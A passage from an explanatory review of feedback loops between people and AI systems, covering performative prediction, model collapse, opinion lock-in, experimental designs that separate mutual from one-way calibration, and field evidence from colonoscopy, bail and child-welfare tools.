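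Sühr and colleagues recommend that companies check the quality of human decisions before training on them. A hospital could follow up with patients, ask outside experts to confirm diagnoses, or train only on cases where it is confident of the answer. Reducing the influence of bad advice on people might also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports an experiment, using the same kind of tissue samples as Vicente and Matute, in which warnings made people less likely to inherit an AI's bias.

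### When the prediction changes the outcome

In both experiments, the correct answer did not depend on the system's output. But some predictions change the thing they predict. If a video site predicts that people will watch a video for a long time, it will show the video more prominently, and people will watch more of it. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes such loops from loops in which the training data depend on decisions based on earlier predictions.

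Researchers call this performative prediction, after a framework that Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt introduced in 2020. A model is performatively stable if developers who deploy it and retrain on the resulting data get the same model back. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how much the data can shift when the model changes. The loss is the penalty for errors that training tries to minimise; γ measures how strongly it curves, and β measures how quickly its slope can change. The condition holds when the model has only a small influence on the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that if the influence is strong, a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute.

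Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that retraining can still work when the influence is strong, provided some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. On the video site, this part might be the quality of the video. Suppose the time that people spend watching is a mixture of quality and the site's prediction. A model retrained on those times will then predict

new prediction = a × quality + b × old prediction

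If a is 0.1 and b is 0.9, the prediction has nine times the weight of quality. Say a video's quality is worth 20 minutes, but the first model predicts 60. People will watch for 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 60 = 56 minutes, so the second model will predict 56 and the third 52.4. The predictions approach 20 because quality moves watch time in that direction every round. The gap shrinks by a tenth each time, so after 22 rounds about a tenth of the original gap remains.

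If b is above 1, the prediction moves further away each round. Hardt's remedy is to add a penalty for large predictions during training, which divides the right-hand side of the equation by a number greater than 1. With b at 1.1 and a divisor of 1.5, the predictions settle, but the prediction for this video settles at 5 minutes while people watch it for 7.5. All the other predictions shrink in the same proportion, so the videos stay in the right order. The site could still use the predictions to choose what to recommend, but they would be badly calibrated. Hardt shows that under the model's assumptions, two rounds of retraining are enough to work out the strength of the feedback and the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the prediction.

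The part that doesn't depend on the system may still be wrong. If a hospital trains the system on diagnoses, that part is what the doctors would have written without it, including any mistakes they all make. Retraining could then settle on the doctors' habits even though the theorem holds.

### How much fresh data does a loop need?

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text from earlier models. Suppose 80% of each new training set comes from the previous model and 20% is fresh text from people. Any difference between the model's writing and human writing will shrink by a fifth each round, leaving about a tenth of it after ten rounds. If developers also keep all the old training data, which is common practice, reducing the difference to a tenth would take on the order of 100,000 rounds. With no fresh text, the model in this idealised theory would stay exactly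 as it was. Real models can get worse, because repeated training on generated text can make them lose rare words and ideas.

The calculation assumes that the fresh text is independent of the model. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue in *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) that this may no longer be true. People who consult an AI system before they write or decide may produce data that is human in origin but already shaped by the system. Filtering out machine-written text wouldn't solve this, nor would paying people to write something new if they had already absorbed the system's way of thinking. They acknowledge that there isn't yet enough evidence to say how often people hand over their judgement in this way, and that nobody has studied the full loop, in which people's writing becomes more alike and then trains the systems that made it so.

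### Counting the same opinion twice

A loop can also make people and an AI system too confident, because each takes the other's opinion as new evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which one AI adviser and many users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user takes measurements, combines them with the AI's latest estimate and tells the AI the result. The AI combines everyone's estimates and reports back. Users treat this report as independent evidence, although it already includes their earlier estimates.

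The outcome depends on the number of users and on how much each side trusts the other. The group settles on a false answer if

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

Trust of 1 means taking the other side's stated certainty at face value, and trust of 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that weight. In simulations where the number of users multiplied by both sides' trust levels was 0.9, the estimates approached the true value. Where this product was 1.1, every run settled confidently on a false value. With 100 users, trust just above 0.1 on both sides is enough to raise the product above 1.

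This happens because early measurements keep returning. If a measurement returns with half its previous weight each time, its total weight is at most twice the original (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If its weight doubles each time, it soon outweighs every new measurement, and any error in it becomes permanent. The threshold is less alarming than it looks for a system with millions of users, because trust in each individual may fall as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues also note that people can check facts elsewhere, which the model leaves out.

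They ran a second simulation in which GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played both the 100 users and the adviser. The users started with different opinions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In one run, opinions that had begun in two camps were almost identical after 200 rounds. These questions have no agreed answer, so the simulation shows opinions converging but not people becoming less accurate. The same language model playing every part may also make agreement more likely than it would be among real people. (Qiu and colleagues looked for a similar loss of diversity in real chat logs.)

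One remedy is to teach a system to recognize which reports contain new evidence. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests this in a simulation with language models. In each of three rounds, a model receives a report derived from AI output, and one to three simulated people repeat it. The more confident the model is, the more people repeat it. Models trained to give less weight to these inherited reports drifted less and ended up with smaller errors, with average reductions of 65% to 91% depending on the model and the measure. Outside a simulation, developers would first have to find out where people got their opinions, which is often hard.

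### Systems that drift apart

Competing AI advisers could push groups of users further apart, even though a single shared adviser may make its users more alike. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* that this could happen if people choose the AI system that best fits their politics and each system then learns from its own users. In an earlier experiment they cite, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when participants earned money for accuracy.

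Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical language models on simulated feedback. For one model in each pair, 90% of the simulated users were Democrats, and for the other, 90% were Republicans. They then asked both models 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. The two models in a pair disagreed on 41% of the questions for one type of model, 21% for another and 12% for a third. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers didn't train pairs on identical feedback for comparison. But in every run, the model with mostly Democratic feedback leaned further towards Democrats' answers than its partner.

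The researchers then simulated 5,000 users and four AI systems that started out similar. Users chose systems close to their own politics, the systems moved towards their users' views, and the small initial differences between systems grew large. When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that each system learned from a random mix of users, most of the divergence disappeared. In a small test with a real language model, mixing the feedback cut the share of differing answers from 32% to 4%.

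So developers could prevent much of this drift, at least within one company. The simulation also assumes that people choose between AI systems based on the differences this kind of training creates, which nobody has tested. People choose between Grok and Claude partly along political lines, but they may not notice or care about these differences.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, model a broader decline, in which people rely more on AI, write less varied text, and so supply poorer data for the next system. Their equations link human ability, the quality of data and the capability of AI. Without outside help such as education, human ability settles at

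ability = a × (1 − u) / (b × u)

where u is the share of thinking that people leave to AI, a is how fast ability grows with use, and b is how fast it fades through reliance. If a and b are equal, ability settles at 4 when u is 20% and at 0.25 when u is 80%. In the simulations, low reliance leads to improvement on all three measures, and high reliance leads to a stable state with little diversity.

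The decline follows directly from the model's assumption that reliance erodes ability, so the simulations are not evidence that the decline will happen. Wu and colleagues call the model conceptual and say they have not validated it quantitatively. The model also leaves out the possibility that people learn from an accurate system, as they did in the experiment with moving dots.

There is some evidence that people can help preserve diversity. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a study in which networks of participants revised one another's stories. AI-only networks lost diversity, while networks that included people kept a better balance between diversity and creativity.

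## Which experiments can tell mutual calibration from one-way adjustment?

An experiment can tell mutual calibration from one-way adjustment only if it manipulates the person and the system separately and scores both against the correct answers. Growing agreement between them isn't enough, because it can arise in several ways.

Suppose a doctor estimates that a share b of some group of patients is ill, and a model estimates a share m. On each trial, the doctor moves towards the model by a fraction α of the gap between them, and the model moves towards the doctor by a fraction β:

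new b = b + α × (m − b)

new m = m + β × (b − m)

Subtracting one line from the other gives

new gap = (1 − α − β) × gap

The gap therefore depends only on the sum of α and β. If only the doctor adjusts, with α = 0.2 and β = 0, the gap after ten trials is 0.8^10, or 11% of its starting size. If both adjust, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, it is also 11%.

Freezing the model distinguishes mutual calibration from one-way adjustment. In the one-way pair, the gap still shrinks to 11% of its original size after ten trials. In the mutual pair, only the doctor now adjusts, so the gap shrinks to only 0.9^10, or 35%, of its original size.

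The pairs also settle on different estimates. If the doctor starts at 50% and the model at 80%, the one-way pair ends at 80% and the mutual pair at 65%. We can't tell from either result who was right. If 80% of the patients are ill, one-way adjustment corrects the doctor's estimate, while mutual adjustment leaves both sides 15 points too low, even though the model started out correct. If 50% are ill, one-way adjustment moves the doctor from the correct estimate to one 30 points too high.

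The two sides may not be responding to each other. Suppose the true share is 65%, and the doctor and the model each learn from outcomes, moving a fifth of the way to the truth on every trial. The doctor's estimates go 50%, 53%, 55.4%, and the model's go 80%, 77%, 74.6%. The mutual pair produces exactly the same numbers, so you couldn't tell the two cases apart even with a complete record of both sides' estimates. You could tell them apart by freezing the model at 80%, because the doctor in the mutual pair would then move toward 80%, while the doctor who learns from outcomes would still move toward 65%.

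*Mirroring and beyond* (Hasson and Frith, 2016) illustrates the same problem with two musicians. If both play to a metronome, they can be closely synchronised without hearing each other. In an experiment by Ivana Konvalinka and colleagues, pairs tapped a beat while the researchers controlled who heard whose taps. According to *The ADaptation and Anticipation Model (ADAM) of sensorimotor synchronization*, people synchronised equally well with a human partner who adjusted to them and with a metronome that didn't.

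The timing of the taps did show the direction of influence. When two people can hear each other, a long interval between either person's taps tends to come before a long interval between the other's. When only one can hear the other, only that person's intervals follow the partner's in this way. *Oxytocin improves synchronisation in leader-follower interaction* also reports this one-way pattern. Other researchers applied the method to two professional string quartets and found that in one, the other players adjusted to the first violinist more than she adjusted to them.

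A researcher could look in the same way at whether a system's changes follow its user's. But a system that developers retrain eight times provides only eight changes to analyze, far fewer than the hundreds of intervals in a few minutes of tapping. The method can also mislead when both sides react to the same outcomes, because the slower side will seem to follow the other, so interfering with one side is more reliable.

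### A live system and a frozen one

*Co-adaptation in a Handwriting Recognition System* (2014) reports an early attempt to separate people's learning from the computer's. Fifteen people played a game in which they wrote the 26 lowercase letters in random order and then saw a score for the session. The computer learned to read their writing as they learned to write for it. The researchers also constructed a comparison in which the computer didn't adapt, but they acknowledge that a separate group whose computer never changed would have been better. People who play with a learning computer may write differently from those who don't, because they have less reason to tidy up a letter if the computer will soon learn to read it anyway.

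Researchers can also vary how fast the system adapts. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) used five rates, from 0 (frozen) to 1. Several rates allow a stricter test than two, because results that follow a predicted curve are harder to explain another way than a single difference. In the model of the doctor and the system, with α at 0.1, the gap after ten trials should be 35% when β is 0, 11% when β is 0.1 and 3% when β is 0.2. The game also reversed left and right in some trials, which would make it harder to do well by returning the cursor to a remembered place.

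A live system can outperform a frozen one for reasons other than adapting to its user. Its developers may be training it on outcomes, or people may try less hard when they notice that the frozen system ignores them. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a study of assistants that offer help without being asked, several people with a frozen assistant noticed that their ratings didn't seem to affect it. A third group had a mixture of adaptive and frozen sessions, partly to make the hypothesis harder to guess, but several people in it could still identify which sessions reflected their feedback.

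### Someone else's updates

In a yoked control, the participant uses a system that replays the changes another person's behaviour produced. The system changes as much and as often as a live one but doesn't respond to the person using it. If yoked participants do as well as those with a live system, the benefit didn't depend on the system responding to its own user.

This comparison works only if the two people differ. Suppose a new doctor receives the estimates the model gave in the mutual pair as it moved from 80% towards 65%. If she also starts at 50% and learns at the same rate, her estimates will match the original doctor's exactly, even though the model isn't responding to her. If she starts at 20%, the gap between her estimate and the model's after ten trials will be about 14 points, compared with 6 if the model had been responding to her. Researchers should therefore yoke people to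 partners whose early errors were unlike their own.

### Exchanging partners

Swapping partners can reveal errors that cancel out within a pair. Suppose 60% of a group of patients are ill. One system estimates 70%, and the doctor using it has learned to subtract 10 points. Another estimates 80%, and the doctor using it has learned to subtract 20, so both doctors arrive at the correct 60%. If they swap systems, the doctor who subtracts 10 points will arrive at 70%, and the one who subtracts 20 will arrive at 50%.

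*NestRL* found something similar in AI agents. It paired nine agents that had learned a cooking game alongside a partner with partners from other training runs. The agents did much worse with these new partners, sometimes even when both had learned to make the same recipe. They had apparently come to depend on habits they shared with their original partner.

*Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies* (2024) reports a study of ten employees of a company, all those in the work group with the necessary expertise. Each day, participants labelled 20 examples, 14 of which a model had predicted to be anomalies. Some trained their own model throughout, while two swapped models halfway. With only one swapped pair, it is hard to separate the effect of the swap from differences between the two people. To protect the staff, the researchers also couldn't link a model's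 performance to a particular person, so they couldn't follow an individual's learning alongside the model's.

If doctors and AI systems perform worse after they swap partners, one side or both may have adapted. For example, a system that has learned the habits of a doctor who never changed will do badly with someone else. To find out which side changed, researchers can pair the experienced doctor with a copy of the original system, and the trained system with a new doctor. A new doctor can also reveal an error that every pair has learned to cancel in the same way, which swaps among experienced doctors would miss.

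### Pushing each side in turn

Researchers can also change one side's estimate and see whether the other follows. Suppose the doctor and the model have settled on an estimate, and the researchers raise the model's by 10 points. In the one-way pair, the doctor will adjust until both are 10 points higher. In the mutual pair, both will adjust and end 5 points higher. If the researchers instead raise the doctor's estimate by 10 points, perhaps by showing her a run of cases in which the illness is unusually common, the one-way pair will return to the original estimate, while the mutual pair will again end 5 points higher.

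The effects of small pushes are hard to detect. A doctor who closes a tenth of a 10-point gap moves by one point on the next trial. If her estimates vary by about 10 points for other reasons, it takes around 400 pushes to distinguish that shift from the noise. The shift may not show up in stated beliefs at all, since 76.4% of the changes in Biswas and colleagues' data were smaller than five points. The effects of large pushes are easier to detect, but people may notice the pushes and become suspicious.

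*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) measures how many rounds a player in a repeated game takes to recover after an opponent makes a large change in strategy, such as switching from cooperating to defecting. The paper reports averages of 5.4 rounds for people and 3.7 for AI players. But it also reports a recovery time of 3.2 rounds for people facing fixed-strategy opponents, when there should have been no switch to recover from, so the method is more useful than these numbers.

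### What can stand in for a frozen person

Researchers can reset an AI system to an earlier state, but they can't reset a person, because people remember earlier cases, improve with practice and get tired. Withholding the correct answers doesn't stop people from changing either. In Li, Yang and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence drifted towards the AI's even without feedback.

The best substitute is probably to test each version of a system on people who have never used the system, so that practice with it can't explain any improvement between versions. This is expensive, because testing eight versions with 50 people each takes 400 people.

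Experiments with recorded answers are easier to run. People judge every case once, before the system has advised anyone, and the system trains on those same judgements in each round. But because the judgements don't change in response to the system's advice, these experiments can only show what the system learns from people working alone.

Researchers can also replace the person with a program. *The fruits of our labour*, a study of how people coordinate, replaced human partners with two programmed ones. One made the choice that suited the participant 80% of the time, and the other made an unhelpful choice equally often. To test an AI system, researchers could simulate the person using Li and Steyvers's equation for how people read confidence scores, with its two parameters fixed at a newcomer's values, though the simulation would be only as realistic as the equation.

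In *Human as a Knowledge Augmenter in Human–AI Interaction*, Cha used two such substitutes in an experiment with 127 doctors, none of them radiologists. About half sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, and the others distinguished fluid in the lungs from pneumonia. In each of four rounds, a doctor took a test of 20 images, studied seven others for 12 seconds each, and labelled 30 more. A small neural network then retrained on the doctor's labels. One group saw the correct diagnosis with each study image. The control group saw the study images without diagnoses and hardly improved, so it approximated people who don't learn.

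By the last round, the doctors who saw the diagnoses were more accurate than the control group on both tasks, by 0.77 and 1.01 standard deviations, and their networks were more accurate than the control group's, by 0.55 and 1.02. When Cha replaced the doctors with simulated labellers, the labellers also learned from the diagnoses, but the networks they taught didn't improve meaningfully. Experiments with simulated people can therefore give different results from experiments with real ones.

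The experiment shows that a network responds to its doctor, but not that a doctor responds to the network. Although Cha describes the process as learning in both directions, the doctors learned from correct diagnoses and never saw the network's predictions. The study images came from the network's own training data, so the result still suggests that developers could get better labels by teaching people with data they already have.

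### Taking the AI away

Testing people without the AI shows what they have learned about the task rather than about their adviser. In *Reciprocal learning in human–machine collaboration*, Nixdorf, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count only learning about the task or its context, not learning about a partner in order to communicate better. By that definition, Li and Steyvers's participants would have learned nothing, because there was nothing to learn about the dots.

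This definition is too narrow for calibration. Someone who learns that events an AI rates 60% likely happen only a third of the time will make better decisions while they use that AI. But they may lose that benefit without it, so a study needs to test people both with and without the AI. Likewise, it should test each saved version of the AI on new cases with no person involved.

### Scoring against the truth

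All of these designs can show who responds to whom, but only the correct answers can show whether the response helped. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, measure miscalibrated trust as the reward that a team lost:

trust calibration distance = total reward from the best decisions − total reward from the actual decisions

If each correct decision earns one point and a pair gets 80 out of 100 right, the pair is 20 points from a perfect score. It can't reduce that distance just by agreeing more often.

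However, the measure treats every error as a failure of trust. Suppose the doctor and the model were both wrong about 12 of the 20 patients. Neither could have given the other the right answer, so only eight errors came from following the wrong opinion. To separate the two, researchers need each side's estimate from before the discussion. (Henrique and Santos also built an algorithm that predicts which opinions to trust. On data from earlier studies, it increased rewards by 10% to 38%, but they haven't tested how people would respond to it.)

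### A study that combines the designs

One study could combine all of these methods using imaginary patients whose true condition the researchers know. For each patient, the participant would see a picture of a tissue sample and the system would receive blood-test results, so each would have information the other lacked. The participant would state the probability that the patient is ill, see the system's estimate, and then give a final answer.

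Each session would have 60 patients, and both sides would learn the outcome for 20 of them. Between sessions, the system would retrain on those outcomes and, for the other 40 patients, on the participant's first estimates. It would start out overconfident. The study would need four groups of 100 people:

- Live: the system retrains on the participant's own estimates.
- Frozen: the system never changes.
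- Yoked: the participant gets the versions produced by someone in the live group who made different errors in the first session.
- Hidden: the system retrains on the participant's estimates, but the participant never sees its advice.

The experiment would run for six sessions over three weeks. Everyone would work alone in the first session and under their group's conditions in the next three. In the fifth, the three groups with advice would judge 20 patients with their usual system, 20 with another participant's system and 20 alone. The pushes would come in the last session so that they couldn't affect the earlier results. Half of the participants would see scores that were 10 points too high. The other half would first study extra patients, most of them ill, and the researchers would then retrain the system to see whether its scores followed the participants' judgments.

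The main measure would be the average squared error of the probability estimates, because one session gives too few estimates to measure a person's calibration error reliably. If 60 estimates fall into ten groups of six, even someone whose 50% estimates are perfectly calibrated will seem to be off by about 16 points on average in that group, through chance alone. The researchers could still measure the system's calibration error precisely by running it on thousands of new patients. If people's average squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, comparing groups of 100 people gives about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02.

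Moghaddam and Alipour argue that studies of this kind should follow the same partners over repeated episodes, track reliance throughout, and compare each pair with the better of its two members working alone. The last comparison is demanding because, in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that they cite, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone.

Agreement in the live group could grow under every hypothesis in the table, so an increase wouldn't show which one is correct. The table is based on the assumption that when only one side adjusts, the adjustment helps.

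| Hypothesis | Who follows when the other is pushed? | Error of final answers in the frozen group, compared with the hidden group | Live system, compared with a copy trained only on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side learns only from outcomes | Neither | Falls equally | Equally accurate |
| Only the person adjusts to the other | The person | Falls more | Equally accurate |
| Only the system adjusts to the other | The system | Falls equally | More accurate |
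| Both adapt and settle on shared errors | Both | Falls less, or rises | Less accurate |
| Mutual calibration | Both | Falls more | More accurate |

If calibration is mutual, the live group should also end up more accurate than the frozen group. If it doesn't, the person and the system may be correcting the same error twice. If the live and yoked groups do equally well, the system could have learned as much from somebody else's estimates. Comparing the live group's systems with the hidden group's would show whether seeing advice made people better or worse at teaching the system. The results might also fit none of the rows, for example if the person improves while the system gets worse.

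At 25 minutes a session, the study would take 1,000 hours of participants' time, or $12,000 at the $12 an hour paid in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*. Dropout is a larger risk than cost, because if people with an unhelpful system leave more often, the remaining participants will make that system look better than it was.

### How the main experiments score

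Most of the main experiments kept one side fixed, didn't measure its changes, or had no correct answer. The game in which people and GPT-5 described tangrams to each other comes close to passing all four tests in the table. But the researchers didn't keep either side fixed, so they can't say how much each side's changes contributed. Success in the game also depends on understanding a partner, not on stated confidence. The experts and models that used Fusion to classify messages learned from each other too, but researchers would need independent labels to rule out the possibility that the two had come to agree on the expert's errors.

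| Experiment | Did the person change? | Did the system change? | Did each respond to the other? | Did error fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Steyvers, confidence scores | Yes | No | Only the person | Yes, for the person |
| Treiman and colleagues, ultimatum game | Yes | Not measured | The person responded to being told about the training | No correct answer |
| Chasnov and colleagues, cost games | Yes | Yes | Yes | No correct answer, only costs |
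| Jones and colleagues, tangrams | Yes | Its messages did, but not the underlying model | Mostly the person; both when the prompt encouraged it | Yes |
| Sühr and colleagues, knapsacks | Answers varied with the quality of the advice | No, the retraining was only modelled | Only the person | Yes, with the better networks |
| Glickman and Sharot, faces | Yes | Trained once, then fixed | The system learned from one group and influenced another | No, bias grew |
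| *The Design of Reciprocal Learning between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, messages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the system |
| Cha, chest X-rays | Yes | Yes | Only the system | Yes, for both |

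## What can records of real use show?

Records of real use can show that people changed after an AI system arrived, and sometimes that the system caused the change. They seldom show that the people and the system influenced each other. To show that, a record must include, for every case, the person's judgement before the advice, the advice, the final decision, the outcome, and the version of the system.

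Suppose a clinic's doctors overrode a system's yes-or-no advice in 20% of cases in January and 10% in June. At least three different histories could produce that drop:

| | January | June, if doctors trust the advice more | June, if the advice is better | June, if doctors have picked up the system's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor overrides the advice | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Doctor's first judgement differs from the advice | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
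| Doctor's first judgement is right | 75% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Advice is right | 80% | 80% | 90% | 80% |

A clinic that stores only the advice and the final decision has only the top row, so it can't tell which history produced its records. It also needs to store the system's version number, because advice can become more accurate even if the system hasn't changed, for example when June's patients are easier to diagnose. If the clinic knows which version it used each month, it can run both versions on the same old cases and check whether the system itself improved.

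Even a very large record of decisions can lack the data needed to show whether a tool influenced them. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* compares judges' decisions with an assessment tool's recommendations in 251,917 hearings from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without bail in 88% of cases. A judge who released everyone without bail and never read the assessment would have matched it 88% of the time, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that the tool influenced judges.

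Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that a history of someone's conversations with an assistant leaves out how the person interpreted the answers and who else advised them.

### Endoscopists after a period with AI

Two studies of colonoscopy show how hard it is to tell whether using AI has changed a doctor's skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The same 19 experienced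 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

The mix of patients may also have changed. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones, so if the share of older patients fell by 10 percentage points, detection would fall by about 2 points even if doctors' skill stayed the same. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the drop remained. But the reason for the examination was missing in 37% of cases, which limits any such adjustment.

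Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed all four centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The study had no similar centres without AI to show how much the suspension mattered. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the season as another possible explanation.

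I doubt that lost skill fully explains the Polish study's results. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth. Either the doctors had become less attentive even with the AI's help, or the new patients had fewer adenomas.

Doctors in Poland couldn't choose when to use the AI, because its use depended on the date. Where doctors can choose, their choices alone can make the AI seem to have a large effect that it doesn't have. If they switched it on only for patients over 60, they would find adenomas in about 36% of patients examined with it and 15% of those examined without it, even if the software did nothing.

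Practice also complicates the results of a Norwegian trial that followed doctors for longer. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) recorded 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
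|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors' rate fell in the last phase but stayed above its first-phase level, mostly because the doctors who found fewer polyps did very few of the last examinations. If every doctor had repeated their own rate from the first phase, the group's rate in the last phase would have been 35.8%. The doctors had also had about 17 more months of practice by then. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, they found no significant lasting gain or loss in either group.

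They suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any loss of skill might fade after doctors stop. But the Norwegian result is also compatible with a lasting loss, because its margin of error for experienced doctors runs from a drop of about 5 points to a rise of about 2.

Both studies examine whether the software influences the doctor. Neither examines whether the doctor influences the software, and the Norwegian team used the same version of the software throughout.

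### Judges who saw a score in half their cases

Randomly deciding who sees the advice removes most of these rival explanations. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even.

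*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge had seen it, and in 69.9% when the judge had not. Without the second figure, a reader could easily have credited the tool with far more influence than the 5.6 points it added.

It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, because the decision alters the outcome. A person in jail can't miss court or commit a crime in town, so a judge who jailed everyone would have a spotless record. The trial gets round this problem of selective labels with some simple algebra. Count it as an error to release someone who then offends, or to demand bail from someone who would not have offended. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly. But if π is the share of people who would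 offend if released without bail, then

error rate = (released and offended) + (1 − π) − (released and did not offend)

Cases were randomly chosen to come with a score, so π should be about the same in both groups, and it cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other. In the interim counts for new crimes, 21.3% of people in the group with scores went free without bail and committed a new crime, and 53.1% went free without bail and did not. The figures for the other group were 22.4% and 52.4%. The error rate was just under 2 points lower with the scores, but chance could easily shift that difference by 7 points in either direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement on any of the outcomes they studied. The method assumes that showing the judge a score affects the arrested person only through the judge's decision.

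A second trial, in Utah, has a fuller record. Judges there decided from paperwork alone, without a hearing, so the data in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) include everything the judges saw, including police officers' sworn accounts of each arrest. The trial covers 9,855 cases. Judges demanded cash bail against the tool's recommendation in 52.7% of all cases when they could not see it and in 46.1% when they could. Overall agreement rose from about 42% to 48%. The Utah judges disagreed with the tool far more than the Wisconsin judge did, but seeing its recommendation changed their decisions by almost the same amount. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, likewise concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions so far.

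The Utah paper also questions what counts as a correct decision. Bail might prevent one person from offending, make no difference to a second, and push a third into crime. A judge can't distinguish these cases from a score for the risk after release, even a perfectly calibrated one. Imai and colleagues therefore propose "triage scores", which weigh what would happen under each possible decision.

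In both trials, the same judge sometimes saw the score and sometimes didn't, which makes calibration harder to study. Suppose a judge learns from the scores that old convictions matter less than they had thought. The judge would then decide differently in the cases without scores too, so the gap between the two groups would shrink and successful learning would look like a tool with no effect. The Wisconsin analysis assumes that one case doesn't influence another and reports some evidence for this. The Penda study in Nairobi compared different clinicians, so learning could show up in the fall in red alerts.

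The assessment tool used a fixed formula, so these trials identify the score's influence on the judge and leave the reverse unseen.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a test that would have been unethical to run on purpose. For most calls from August 2016 onward, workers on the county's child-welfare hotline saw a score from 1 to 20 estimating the risk that the child would be removed from home or reported again. The workers decided which calls to investigate, but they needed a supervisor's approval to drop the riskiest cases, which the tool flagged for mandatory investigation. Because of the fault, the tool sometimes received wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real entries, and displayed the wrong score.

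In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions, using 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch. Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the tool flagged, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. Where the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they often had the correct information.

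Workers who never looked at the score would also have investigated more of the families who were really at higher risk, so we can't conclude that the workers spotted the errors. The comparison over time suggests that they did respond to the tool. Among cases that met the tool's criteria for a flag, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards, while the share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45%.

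However, among the cases that should have carried a flag, workers investigated roughly the same share whatever score appeared on the screen. So part of the rise after the launch may have come from something other than the displayed score, such as workers reading the records more carefully.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at what investigators decided after visiting families. Among families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. This supports the workers' choices, although it covers only the families they chose to investigate, and investigators can misjudge whether a child is safe.

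The study gives evidence that the tool influenced workers and that this influence had limits. The records don't include what each worker thought before seeing the score, so they can't show whether a worker noticed an error or ignored the tool. The study also doesn't show any influence the workers had on the tool, because the developers had trained the model on referrals from 2010 to 2014 and the study didn't follow any later version.

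### When chance decides who gets a case

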